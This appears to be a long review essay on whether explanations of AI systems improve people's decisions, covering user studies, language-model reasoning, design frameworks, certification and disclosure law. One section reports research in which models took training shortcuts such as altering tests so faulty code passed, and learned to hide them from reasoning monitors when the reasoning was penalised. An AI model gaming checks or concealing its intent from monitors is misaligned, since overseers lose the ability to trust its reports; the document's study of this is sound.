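The easiest remedies concern reporting. Peters and Carman want journals to ask for a justification of the sample size, participants' relevant background and a statement of how far the results should generalise. They also suggest a checklist to remind authors to name the people they studied and consider using the past tense. These changes would make papers more honest but would not extend the evidence, since a finding that 40 German students "preferred" a chart does not show what nurses would prefer.

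Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a group that sees empty explanations, which would require about 50% more participants in a two-group study. Researchers would also have to make sure the empty explanations really were empty, and in medicine they might have to avoid misleading people making real decisions.

Shared measures would take individual researchers little effort to use, but someone has to develop and validate them first. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues offer standard names and definitions for what researchers measure and a list of existing questions, but no new instruments. They advise researchers who can recruit only a few clinicians to interview them thoroughly instead of running a tiny experiment. This is good advice for improving a particular product, but measuring how much explanations help still requires studies with more people.

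### Integrative experiments

Almaatouq and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy called integrative experiment design. Researchers first list the features that might matter, including any that earlier studies suggest. They then run experiments on a wide range of combinations of these features, build a model to predict the effect for untested combinations, and test the model with new experiments.

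Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, carried out this plan in behavioural economics. In public goods games, players can put money into a shared pot, which grows and is then split equally among everyone. In some versions, they can also pay to fine other players. Researchers had disagreed for years about whether such fines leave groups better off.

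The team varied 14 features of the game, such as its length and whether players could talk, and tested 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. They ran the first 320 conditions once each to cover as many combinations of features as possible. The other 40 were 20 new pairs of games, one with fines and one without, and the team repeated each game 8 to 12 times to check their predictions.

On average, fines increased contributions but reduced groups' overall earnings. Across the 20 new pairs, the effect of fines on a standardised measure of earnings ranged from a 29% gain to a 44% loss. The team's models predicted the new results better than lay people and experts did. The best predictor was whether players could communicate, and many features mattered only in combination. For example, the benefit of a longer game depended on whether players could communicate.

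The range from gain to loss overstates the true variation, because the highest and lowest of 20 results will be partly due to luck. I² was 37%, so chance could account for most of the spread. But the team used the same procedure throughout, so the remaining variation should come from the games. In Haag's meta-analysis, it could also come from differences between research teams.

A similar experiment on explanations could vary the model's accuracy, the difficulty of the task, the time limit, whether people get feedback and whether they can check the explanation. Any of these could explain why existing results conflict. Because the researchers would assign all of these features, they could tell much more easily which ones matter and whether they matter only in combination.

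The main obstacle is the number of participants needed to test combinations of features. Eight features with two values each give 256 combinations, 20 give more than a million and 30 more than a billion. Researchers can sample the combinations, or use the model to choose the most informative one to try next, but they still need many people. Almost anyone can play an economic game online, whereas all 82 healthcare studies together had only about 2,800 participants, fewer than half the number in the punishment experiment. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that one integrative experiment takes less effort than all the separate studies that a meta-analysis combines, and that several laboratories could share the work. That is reasonable for tasks that lay people can do, but much less so for tasks that require specialists, such as neurosurgery.

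In a commentary on the proposal, Musslick and colleagues object that integrative design risks being "prematurely exploitative" in fields where researchers are still working out which experiments and theories to use. The objection applies strongly to explanations. A team could spend years mapping when today's heat maps help, and designers could then replace them. Sampling thousands of conditions would not fix a bad trust questionnaire. Researchers would also need to describe each design precisely enough to place it in the space. The inconsistent displays based on the SAT model suggest they cannot yet do this for some kinds of transparency.

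Almaatouq and colleagues accept that ordinary experiments are useful for exploring a new topic and finding out which features might matter. In *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024), they report that the commentaries as a whole increased their confidence in the approach and raised important considerations about how to use it. For explanations, it probably makes sense to develop good measures and placebo comparisons first, and then run large experiments on the features that still seem important.

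Researchers can adopt part of the idea much more easily by sampling tasks as well as people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, took 30 decision tasks from an earlier study and gave each participant ten at random. The researchers did not design the tasks, so they could not pick ones that were especially likely to produce the effect they were looking for. All 30 tasks come from economics research, so the results may not extend to medical diagnosis or plant control. But a study of explanations that used 30 tasks in this way would at least show how much the effect varied between tasks.

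## Do findings from earlier systems carry over to language models?

Most of the experiments described so far tested software built for one job, such as grading tumours or pricing used cars. Testing more tasks would make those results more general, but would not show whether they hold for a new kind of system. Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, answer questions on almost any subject and usually add reasons unprompted. *AutoAnalysis* found that with generative AI, as with earlier systems, people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone, but it did not isolate the effect of the explanations.

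### Where a language model's reasons come from

A heat map over a scan comes from a procedure separate from the classifier. One simple method covers each part of the image in turn and records how much the classifier's output changes. The map can be inaccurate, but researchers can test it by altering the regions it marks and running the classifier again.

A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates its answer, as text. Suppose a lender's chatbot refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's income was too low. The applicant's postcode might have caused the refusal, and the chatbot might have mentioned low income only because it was a plausible thing to write next. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output.

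| What the user sees | How it arises | Why it may be unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The model writes reasons after giving its answer | The reasons had no part in producing the answer |
| Reasoning | The model writes out steps before answering, and they feed into the answer | The steps can omit something that affected the answer |
| Summary of the reasoning | A model condenses those steps | It has the same gaps, plus anything the summary drops or changes |

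Anthropic tested the reasoning of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 by adding hints to questions. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

Many users assume that a language model's explanations describe how it actually reached its answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses at least partly explained how it had reached its answers, especially when it listed steps or cited sources. Three, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

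How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the user wants to know. Someone asking whether most South Americans live in Brazil needs accurate population figures, whether or not the model used them to reach its answer. But the refused applicant, or an auditor checking the lender for discrimination, needs to know what caused the decision. For them, a convincing but unfaithful reason is worse than none, because an applicant wrongly told that their income was too low could raise it and be refused again.

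### Explanations and cited sources

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a language model called "Theta". The researchers had prepared the answers in advance, and half of them were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The last two columns of the table combine the results into overall accuracy. The final column is an extrapolation that assumes people would react the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time.

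| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy, model 50% right | Accuracy, model 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, as they often did with older systems. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). A transparency measure has to have both effects to produce appropriate reliance, and few of the measures tested on older systems did.

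The best design still depends on the model's accuracy. On these figures, sources alone work better than the combination only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 50% accuracy was well below what the best models could achieve. With a model that is right 90% of the time, explanations help mainly by persuading people to accept its answers, and even with the best design, people are right far less often than someone who copies every answer.

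The researchers also chose unusual questions, which fewer than half of a pilot group could answer correctly. People's intuitions therefore tended to favour the wrong answer, which is why participants who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more when it was wrong. Explanations may be less persuasive when people know something about the subject. In *Trust Me on This*, some participants dismissed or overlooked explanations when they felt confident in their own knowledge. Sources raised trust most in that study, but only for factual or technical questions, and people largely ignored them for matters of opinion.

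Participants in the Theta experiment opened a source in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered them, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. People who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. They were still wrong in 63% of these cases, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

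Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made statements that their sources did not support. Such citations could do harm because people may treat the mere presence of a source as a sign of quality. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that a controlled study found citations can increase trust even when they support the answer only weakly. The recommendation to cite sources is therefore incomplete unless someone checks that the sources support the claims.

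*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links individual claims in a model's answer to evidence in research papers. Twenty-six people used both this interface and a simpler one. They trusted the language model less with PaperTrail (p = 0.015), but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. This mismatch between trust and behaviour is the opposite of the usual one. The researchers point out that several participants were short of time and made few edits to the model's answers.

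Some explanations contain unintended clues that the answer is wrong. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Still, training a model to write smoother explanations without making its answers more accurate could remove a useful clue.

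### Expressed uncertainty

A language model can also express doubt in words, for instance by writing "I'm not certain, but". Controlled studies have found that such wording can change how much people rely on an answer. Kim and colleagues report that only some versions of hedged wording and of highlighting uncertain passages have led to more appropriate reliance.

Hedges are more useful when they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong, and hedges on 20 of its answers, and the user looks up every hedged answer. If half of the hedged answers are wrong, the user catches ten of the 20 errors. If the hedges are unrelated to accuracy, the user catches only about four, and the 80 answers without hedges may seem more reliable than they are.

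*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues which found that language models often overstate their confidence, particularly on specialised subjects. Newer models may do better, so a designer would have to compare a model's hedges with its errors before showing the hedges to users. A similar difficulty arose in the vehicle experiment, where advice labelled "somewhat confident" was still usually right and the label did not improve decisions overall.

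### Visible reasoning

Palod and colleagues compared several ways of showing a model's reasoning, each with 25 participants. They showed people who had finished secondary school eight answers, half of them wrong, to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough mathematics and science to follow an explanation, but mostly could not solve the problems. They earned a small bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. The table's figures for wrong answers follow from the published results.

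| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements, so the figures do not support such a sharp contrast. Those people accepted more right answers and also more wrong ones, so the better choice depends on whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Each group made only about 200 judgements, and the gain of 6.6 percentage points over seeing nothing could easily be due to chance. Showing both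 sides is worth testing in a larger study.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. In this experiment, the summary produced the smallest gain. Participants also rated the reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, even though both seem to describe that process directly.

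Rewriting the reasoning for readers may not solve the problem. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 people saw solutions to mathematical word problems. Those who saw reasoning designed for users found it more useful and easier to use than standard reasoning, but they did not judge the answers more accurately or become more likely to correct them. The researchers suggest that its extra length may have cancelled out the benefit.

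### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. During training, a model may find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

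Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This was one small run and not part of any model that Google released, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

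OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had already found that a little training pressure on a model's reasoning could improve its behaviour, but that too much taught the model to hide its intent and keep taking shortcuts.

These figures affect how far a reader can trust reasoning that mentions no shortcut. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 10% of tasks and never mentions one it did not take. At the start of Google's run, about 1.2% of the reasoning that mentioned no shortcut would have concealed one. By the end, the figure would have been 3.9%, even though the reasoning would have looked much cleaner. A mention of a shortcut remains good evidence of a problem, but the lack of a mention becomes weaker evidence that the model took no shortcut.

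The reasoning is still useful for monitoring. Naru News describes OpenAI research in which a monitoring program caught 60% of one kind of cheating when it had only a model's actions, and 95% when it also had the reasoning. But that benefit depends on not shaping the reasoning through training. If a company showed the reasoning to customers and then trained the model to write reasoning they liked, that might create the same kind of pressure as Google's accidental penalty. None of these studies tested that, but the possibility is a good reason to be wary of the advice to show users the model's reasoning. A safer design keeps the original reasoning for monitoring, excludes it from any training on what users like, and gives users a separate explanation that is labeled as such. That explanation would need checking too, because it could be even less faithful.

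Researchers disagree about how much written reasoning will reveal in future. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) reports that current models can do little to shape their reasoning on demand, which should make it harder for them to conceal things there. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this much better than other models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. If so, even completely accurate written reasoning would omit part of the process.

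### Language models that explain other models

Designers could avoid relying on a model's explanation of itself by computing the explanation separately and using a language model only to put it into words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this by showing 128 people charts and heat maps that explained other models' behaviour in seven settings, including credit risk and product defects. Each person saw every chart twice, once alone and once with a description by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

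On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the description, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01 (p < 0.001 for both). These ratings measure *perceived* understanding and trust. The researchers did not test whether people had understood the charts, could spot a wrong prediction or relied on the model appropriately. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding description could create an illusion of understanding.

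Two details support that possibility. First, the descriptions went beyond explaining the chart, because the researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The one about defective circuit boards ended by stating that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That sentence could raise trust even among people who had not understood the heat map. Second, participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with a description, a difference that could be due to chance, even though the circuit-board description is about 200 words long. Some people may have skimmed the text, or read it instead of studying the chart.

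The study also had no group that saw an equally long but uninformative text, so part of the effect could be a placebo. A description of a chart can also be wrong, either because the chart misrepresents the model or because the language model misreads the chart. The approach is still promising because designers can check each step. They could start by asking people what the chart shows and including some wrong predictions.

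### Which earlier findings should transfer

Findings about the limits of attention should carry over, because those limits depend more on people than on software. The aviators with four tasks could not make good use of a fuller display, and most of Theta's users never opened a source. Language models may make the problem worse, since they can produce reasons faster than people can read them.

The need to check advice should also carry over. Chatbot users often ask about things they do not know, so they need a practical way to verify the answer even more than users of older systems did. A link to a long report is not a practical way to verify an answer if users are not told where in the report to look.

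Results about particular explanation types are less likely to transfer. A chatbot can name the inputs that mattered, suggest what would change its answer and describe a similar case. These sentences look like a feature attribution, a counterfactual and an example, but they need not come from the calculations that defined those types. When conventional software reports that £3,000 more income would have secured the loan, it has normally worked this out from the lending model, whereas a language model can write the same sentence without doing that calculation. Haag's averages for the three types are therefore weak evidence about a chatbot's versions of them, unless the designer connects the chatbot to software that does the calculations.

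Advice about fixed displays also depends partly on the old technology. A cockpit designer has to decide in advance what each panel shows, whereas a chatbot user can ask for more detail or a simpler version. This makes personalised explanations and explanations on demand much easier to provide, but people still have to ask. When Theta's answer was wrong and came with neither an explanation nor sources, participants wrote a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. They could not receive a reply, so the experiment does not show whether a real conversation would have corrected them, but it suggests that people who are satisfied with a first answer are less likely to ask the questions that might expose its errors.

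Evidence that people can learn when to trust a system may also transfer poorly. A radiologist who uses the same program every day can learn which scans it tends to misread. A chatbot's errors may follow one pattern in history and another in tax law, and the company can replace the underlying model overnight. Some reactions seem stable across models. When Truss and colleagues repeated their study with the older GPT-4o and 63 other people, perceived understanding and trust rose about as much as with the newer model. But if accuracy differs between models, the same rise in trust may not be warranted for both.

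Finally, most of this evidence concerns questions with a right answer, but people also use language models to write and generate ideas, and Kim and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to those uses. A ten-page briefing may be mostly sound but contain two wrong figures, so the person who asked for it does not simply accept or reject it. Researchers would have to measure which errors that person finds and how long it takes, which few of the measures developed for older systems do.

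## Which kinds of recommendation can hold across domains and users?

The same feature can help one group of users and hinder another, so advice to add it everywhere will be wrong for many products. Researchers have responded to this problem in four ways:

- *Keep a few broad principles.* Cappuccio and colleagues drew six from studies of explanation interfaces, including openness about a system's reliability. Such principles are easy to remember and give designers somewhere to start.
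- *Make recommendations conditional.* Haag's suggestion that an explanation should fit the task points this way. If effects vary for reasons that researchers can identify, advice can state those reasons.
- *Standardise the process.* Eiband and colleagues chose this option for the fitness app. Two teams can follow the same procedure and arrive at different designs that suit their own users.
- *Use other assurances.* Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that experts should test and certify AI systems, because explanations of complex models can't be both accurate and easy to understand.

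### Conditional rules

"Fit the explanation to the task" is too vague to test. The experiments already described suggest three rules that are more specific. The minimum gains in the table are only examples.

| | Certainty figure | Link to evidence | Integrated display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People who can also judge the case themselves | People who could not easily answer the question themselves | Operators who do other work while supervising automation |
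| Task | Choosing between two options | Accepting or rejecting a chatbot's factual answers | Noticing faults in a plant |
| Feature | The program's certainty about each piece of advice | The exact passage behind each claim | The automation's activity, beside the equipment it controls |
| Alternative | Advice alone | Answer alone | The same information on a separate screen |
| Outcome | Accuracy rises by at least two points | Users reject at least ten more of every 100 wrong answers, and no more right ones | Operators notice at least ten more of every 100 faults |
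| Condition | Users are right more often than the program on the cases where it is least certain | Checking the passage takes much less time than finding the answer | Operators already look at the main display constantly |

Simple arithmetic shows when certainty figures can improve decisions. Suppose a program is right 90% of the time when it is certain and 60% when it is not, and the two kinds of case are equally common. Someone who always follows it is right 75% of the time. If, working alone, that person would be right on 70% of the uncertain cases, they can reach 80% by using the figure to decide when to rely on their own judgement. If they would be right on only 55%, they should still follow the program on those cases, and the figure should not change what they do.

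Researchers could test this rule by varying the reliability of the least certain advice. Finding gains only where users could do better than that advice would support the rule, while finding equal gains in both conditions, or none in either, would count against it. The results for pilots who received advice about ice fit the rule, because their low-certainty advice was usually wrong. The results for students who chose unmanned vehicles are harder to interpret, because it is unclear how often they would have been right about the low-certainty missions without advice.

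The experiment with the "Theta" model gives some support to the rule about links, although its sources were whole web pages that most participants never opened. A trial would refute the rule if people with accurate links and enough time still accepted as many wrong answers as without links.

The display rule is based on the nuclear simulator experiments, which did not test it directly because the two kinds of display showed different kinds of automation. The rule would fail if crews missed just as many faults after designers moved an agent's activity into the main display.

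Researchers can keep adding conditions to a recommendation until it describes only the experiment it came from. If links to evidence don't help users in a trial, someone defending the recommendation can say that the users were too busy and add a condition about workload. That hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs a new experiment with busy and unhurried users before it becomes advice. Designers also have to find out whether a condition holds for their product, so they still have to study their own users.

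### Methods for finding a design

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, organise that work around three questions:

1. *Who needs the explanation?* The framework distinguishes developers, who debug the model; operators, such as doctors, who use its output; validators, such as auditors; and subjects, such as patients, whom the decisions affect.
2. *What do they need explained?* Designers choose between explaining one prediction and explaining the model's general behaviour, and between showing how inputs affect outputs and showing how the model works internally. Their access to the model and the cost of computing the explanation limit the options.
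3. *How should the explanation reach them?* It can take the form of numbers, pictures, text or an interactive tool.

They illustrate the method with an imaginary hospital whose model estimates the risk that a patient with heart failure will return within 30 days. The user is a clinician with little time, so the designers explain individual predictions. They choose SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input, and present the results as a ranked bar chart with a one-sentence summary.

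Another team could follow the same steps and build something else. The framework's table pairs methods like SHAP with developers and validators, and counterfactuals with operators such as clinicians. Dhar and colleagues describe these pairings as starting points, but a designer looking for one recommendation would find two. The example also contains a mistake that a user test might catch. The chart's three main reasons are a recent emergency visit, low sodium and high blood pressure, but the summary lists earlier readmissions instead of high blood pressure.

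A more serious gap is that none of the three questions covers whether the clinician needs an explanation. Dhar and colleagues tell teams to evaluate their explanations and collect feedback, but leave testing the framework in practice to future work. By Haag's figures, feature attributions improve accuracy by about one percentage point on average, so a team could answer all three questions carefully and still build a chart that hardly helps.

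In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) start from what people do with an explanation. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about imaginary decisions, such as choosing a drug dose with an AI system's advice. From the answers, they catalogued 12 categories of information and 60 actions people might take in response.

Participants most often wanted to compare the output with sources they already trusted, such as clinical guidelines or teaching standards. They also wanted to know who had built the system, why colleagues had rejected its advice, and how quickly someone would respond if they reported an error. These needs have little to do with how a model reaches its output, so a designer who considered only heat maps and bar charts would miss them.

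To use the catalogue, designers state which action each piece of information should lead to, then check whether users take that action. Mansi and colleagues give the example of software that helps welfare workers identify children at risk. The designers might expect a risk score to change which cases workers investigate. If workers say they would instead use the score to start a discussion with a colleague, the designers can redesign the screen to support that discussion.

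This is more useful than a general instruction to study users, because designers must commit to an expectation that could prove wrong. However, acting on an explanation does not necessarily improve the outcome, since a doctor might change a correct dose. Half of the 60 actions are changes in thinking, such as understanding the model better. Participants mentioned these about 2,190 times, compared with 470 times for actions in the system or the outside world. Because the list includes so many mental actions, almost any explanation could count as actionable. The researchers describe their findings as formative, and they have not tested whether the catalogue helps designers build better products.

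*XAIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives more definite advice for augmented reality, in which glasses overlay information on what the wearer sees. Its eight guidelines draw on earlier research, a survey of 506 people and workshops with 12 experts. About 90% of the people surveyed wanted explanations, but only 14% wanted them all the time. One guideline therefore says to keep explanations available but to show them unasked only when the user has attention to spare and at least one other condition holds: the user is surprised by the output, the user is unfamiliar with it, or the system is uncertain. For example, if the glasses tell someone to take an umbrella on a sunny morning, they should explain that rain is due later.

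The researchers tested XAIR on both designers and users, which few developers of guidelines have done. Ten designers sketched explanations for two situations involving recipe recommendations, then read the guidelines and revised their sketches. Nine changed their designs and preferred the new version. But everyone used the guidelines only on the second attempt, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra ten minutes.

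The team then built two of the revised designs and tested them with 12 people. In one situation, the glasses mistook steak for salmon and recommended the wrong recipes. Participants rated the versions with explanations as transparent and trustworthy, and strongly preferred them to versions without explanations. The team did not test the designers' original sketches on users because the designers already preferred the revised ones. That comparison would have shown whether the guidelines improved the product. The glasses also could not detect surprise or workload, so the rule about when to interrupt remains largely untested.

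"Study your users" is useful guidance for finding out whether an explanation is confusing, but a team's own study will rarely show that a clear explanation improves decisions. If a screen confuses 30% of users, a team that watches ten people has a 97% chance of seeing the problem at least once. The fitness-app team learned this way that people overlooked the buttons for more detail. But detecting the small average effect of explanations on accuracy takes far more people than most design teams can recruit.

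A method gives more guidance if a team can use it to decide against building an explanation. Before designing anything, the team could measure how often users make errors with the prediction alone, and ask which of those errors an explanation could help them catch. Guo and colleagues' calculation of an explanation's potential value would work for this. If an explanation could help with almost none of the errors, the team can spend its money elsewhere.

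### Carrying understanding from one system to another

Design methods usually deal with one product at a time, but users may work with several. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) tried to help people apply what they learned about one model to a related one. Their explanations give each input a weight. To estimate a patient's risk of diabetes, for example, the user multiplies each weight by how far the patient is from the average on that input, then adds the results to the average risk.

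To explain a second model, the system shows how the weights change:

> new weights = *A* × old weights + *b*

What *A* and *b* contain depends on how the two models differ:

- *Different cases*, such as large houses instead of small ones: *A* changes nothing, and *b* adds an amount to some of the weights.
- *A different task*, such as predicting heart disease instead of diabetes: *b* is zero, and *A* multiplies each weight by its own number.
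- *Different inputs*, such as height and weight instead of body mass index: *b* is zero, and *A* is a table that converts weights for one set of inputs into weights for the other.

In the health example, age counts 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes, while body mass index counts about the same. If an extra year of age adds 0.5 points to a person's estimated risk of diabetes, it adds 0.8 points to their risk of heart disease. The software penalises unnecessary changes when it calculates the weights, so users have fewer differences to remember.

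Wang and colleagues used models of health risk and air pollution in two experiments, one with 400 people on changes of task and one with 222 people on changes of input. Some participants saw no explanation of the second model, some saw a separate explanation, and some saw how the weights had changed. In the larger experiment, people who saw the changes generally reproduced the second model's calculations best and best understood how the two models differed. Participants in the smaller experiment had more trouble. In its health version, showing the changes was no better than a separate explanation for helping people reproduce the calculations or recall the weights, although it did help them see how the inputs were related.

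These experiments measured whether people understood the models, not whether they made better decisions about health or pollution. The domains were also closely related, sharing data and most of their inputs. Wang and colleagues say the method would not transfer knowledge from house prices to medical diagnosis, needs users who are comfortable with numbers, and does not apply to generative AI. The method is therefore promising for explaining two related models to the same person, but the experiments do not show that a design for nurses would suit lenders.

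Their interviews showed that people who had no explanation of the second model tended to reuse the weights they had learned from the first. A clear explanation in one program could therefore cause mistakes in another, especially if the programs look alike. Designers who consider only their own product could miss this problem.

Personalisation addresses differences between users by adapting the explanation to each one. Naiseh, Jiang and colleagues, in *Personalising Explainable Recommendations*, reviewed 48 papers on this published up to November 2019. One reason for personalising was that people have different goals, since novices may want to learn from a system while experts want to verify its output. Some systems let users choose their own settings, some follow rules that designers write for groups such as doctors and patients, and some learn from each person's behaviour.

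The review is a useful catalogue of methods but does not estimate how much they improve decisions. All 27 papers about building personalised explanations changed the information, and only three also changed the interface. How often a system should explain itself as people gain experience was still an open question.

One of the reviewed systems used shoppers' reviews to decide what to mention in its explanations, so one customer might read about a T-shirt's collar and another about its cuffs. This could make an explanation more relevant, but also less faithful if the system mentioned the collar because the customer liked collars and not because the collar had affected the recommendation. Researchers who test such systems need to measure more than satisfaction, since people will probably be satisfied with an unfaithful explanation if it is what they like to hear.

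Personalising by role is easier to justify than personalising by personality or ability. A hospital knows who is a doctor and who is a patient, and the two make different decisions. The designer still needs evidence that separate versions help, which the dermatology experiment with physicians and the public could not provide.

### Certification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues would avoid much of this work. They criticize attempts to build users' trust by explaining a complex model after it has produced an output. They argue that an accurate account of a large neural network is too complicated for users to follow, while a simple one leaves out or misrepresents what the network did.

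Some researchers compare AI to acetaminophen (paracetamol). Clinical trials showed that the drug works, and doctors have used it safely for decades without fully understanding how. Similarly, experts in each field could test an AI system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify it. Users would rely on the certificate, much as patients rely on the medical profession.

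In support, they cite a study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a biased AI, with explanations, lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. That figure combines the effect of the biased predictions with the effect of the explanations. The explanations did not protect the clinicians, but the figure does not show that they did any harm.

An explanation can leave out most of a calculation and still be useful, so the dilemma that explanations must either confuse or mislead is also less severe than it sounds. A doctor doesn't need to follow millions of operations to notice that a model has based its diagnosis on a label in the corner of an X-ray. The average effect of explanations is a better argument for certification than this dilemma.

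The comparison with drugs also implies testing more than the AI's predictions. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug. The equivalent for decision support would measure the decisions of people who use the AI. Explanations could be one of the features tested, so certification would not have to replace explanations.

A certificate also provides little information about individual cases. One teacher interviewed by Mansi and colleagues saw that a system was 95% accurate and asked what would happen to the other 5%. Someone who has to act on a particular output needs a way to tell whether it is correct, or at least somewhere to report an error.

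Even acetaminophen comes with instructions on the maximum dose and who should avoid it, although the packet has no explanation of how the drug relieves pain. Certified AI systems would need similar information, and standards and laws have begun to require it.

### Duties to disclose

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a transparency standard for autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, in 2022. It covers almost any such system and sets separate requirements for different groups of stakeholders. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, list the six levels for users:

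| Level | What users get |
|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | Information about how the system works, with example scenarios |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A way to get a brief explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | A way to get a brief explanation of what it does in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

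The standard can cover so many products because it describes what a system must offer rather than the effects of offering it. For example, an inspector can check whether a robot vacuum cleaner has a button that explains its last movement, and does not need to measure whether the button helps anyone clean better.

The numbering could mislead designers, however, if they assume a higher level means a better design. According to the standard, higher levels are typically harder to achieve, but that doesn't make them more useful. The army aviators did worse when their display constantly included the automation's reasons. A level 5 system should adapt to its context, which might mean telling a busy pilot less, but that is hard to reconcile with a continuous explanation.

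Schor and colleagues surveyed and interviewed designers about a late draft of the standard. Although the designers considered transparency important but difficult and wanted help with it, many did not find these recommendations particularly appropriate. Their doubts suggest that the levels may be hard to apply, but don't show how the levels would affect users, who might benefit from features that designers dislike or ignore ones they admire.

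Article 13 of the EU's AI Act is broader still. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions on matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The article does not prescribe any type of explanation, such as feature attributions or counterfactuals. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

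Such general rules can be justified even though the effects of transparency vary, because a duty to disclose doesn't have to rest on a prediction that disclosure improves decisions. Suppose a lender must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for its decision. Applicants can use those reasons to correct a mistake in their records or challenge unfair treatment, which justifies the duty even if the lender's decisions become no more accurate. A recommendation to show loan officers the main reasons so that they make fewer mistakes does rest on such a prediction, and it fails if officers do equally well without seeing the reasons.

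Article 13 combines a duty with a prediction. Providers must state a system's accuracy, and inspectors can check whether they have. The prediction is that organisations will then use the output appropriately, which the experiments on overreliance give reason to doubt. A provider could meet every documentation requirement while its customers' staff kept accepting wrong answers.

The same distinction applies to the broad principles that designers already follow. "Be open about the system's reliability" is much easier to defend as a duty than as a way to raise accuracy. Certainty figures help in some tasks but not in others, whereas people who depend on a system always have a legitimate interest in knowing how often it fails. "Personalise explanations" cannot be defended as a duty, so it needs evidence that it helps people.

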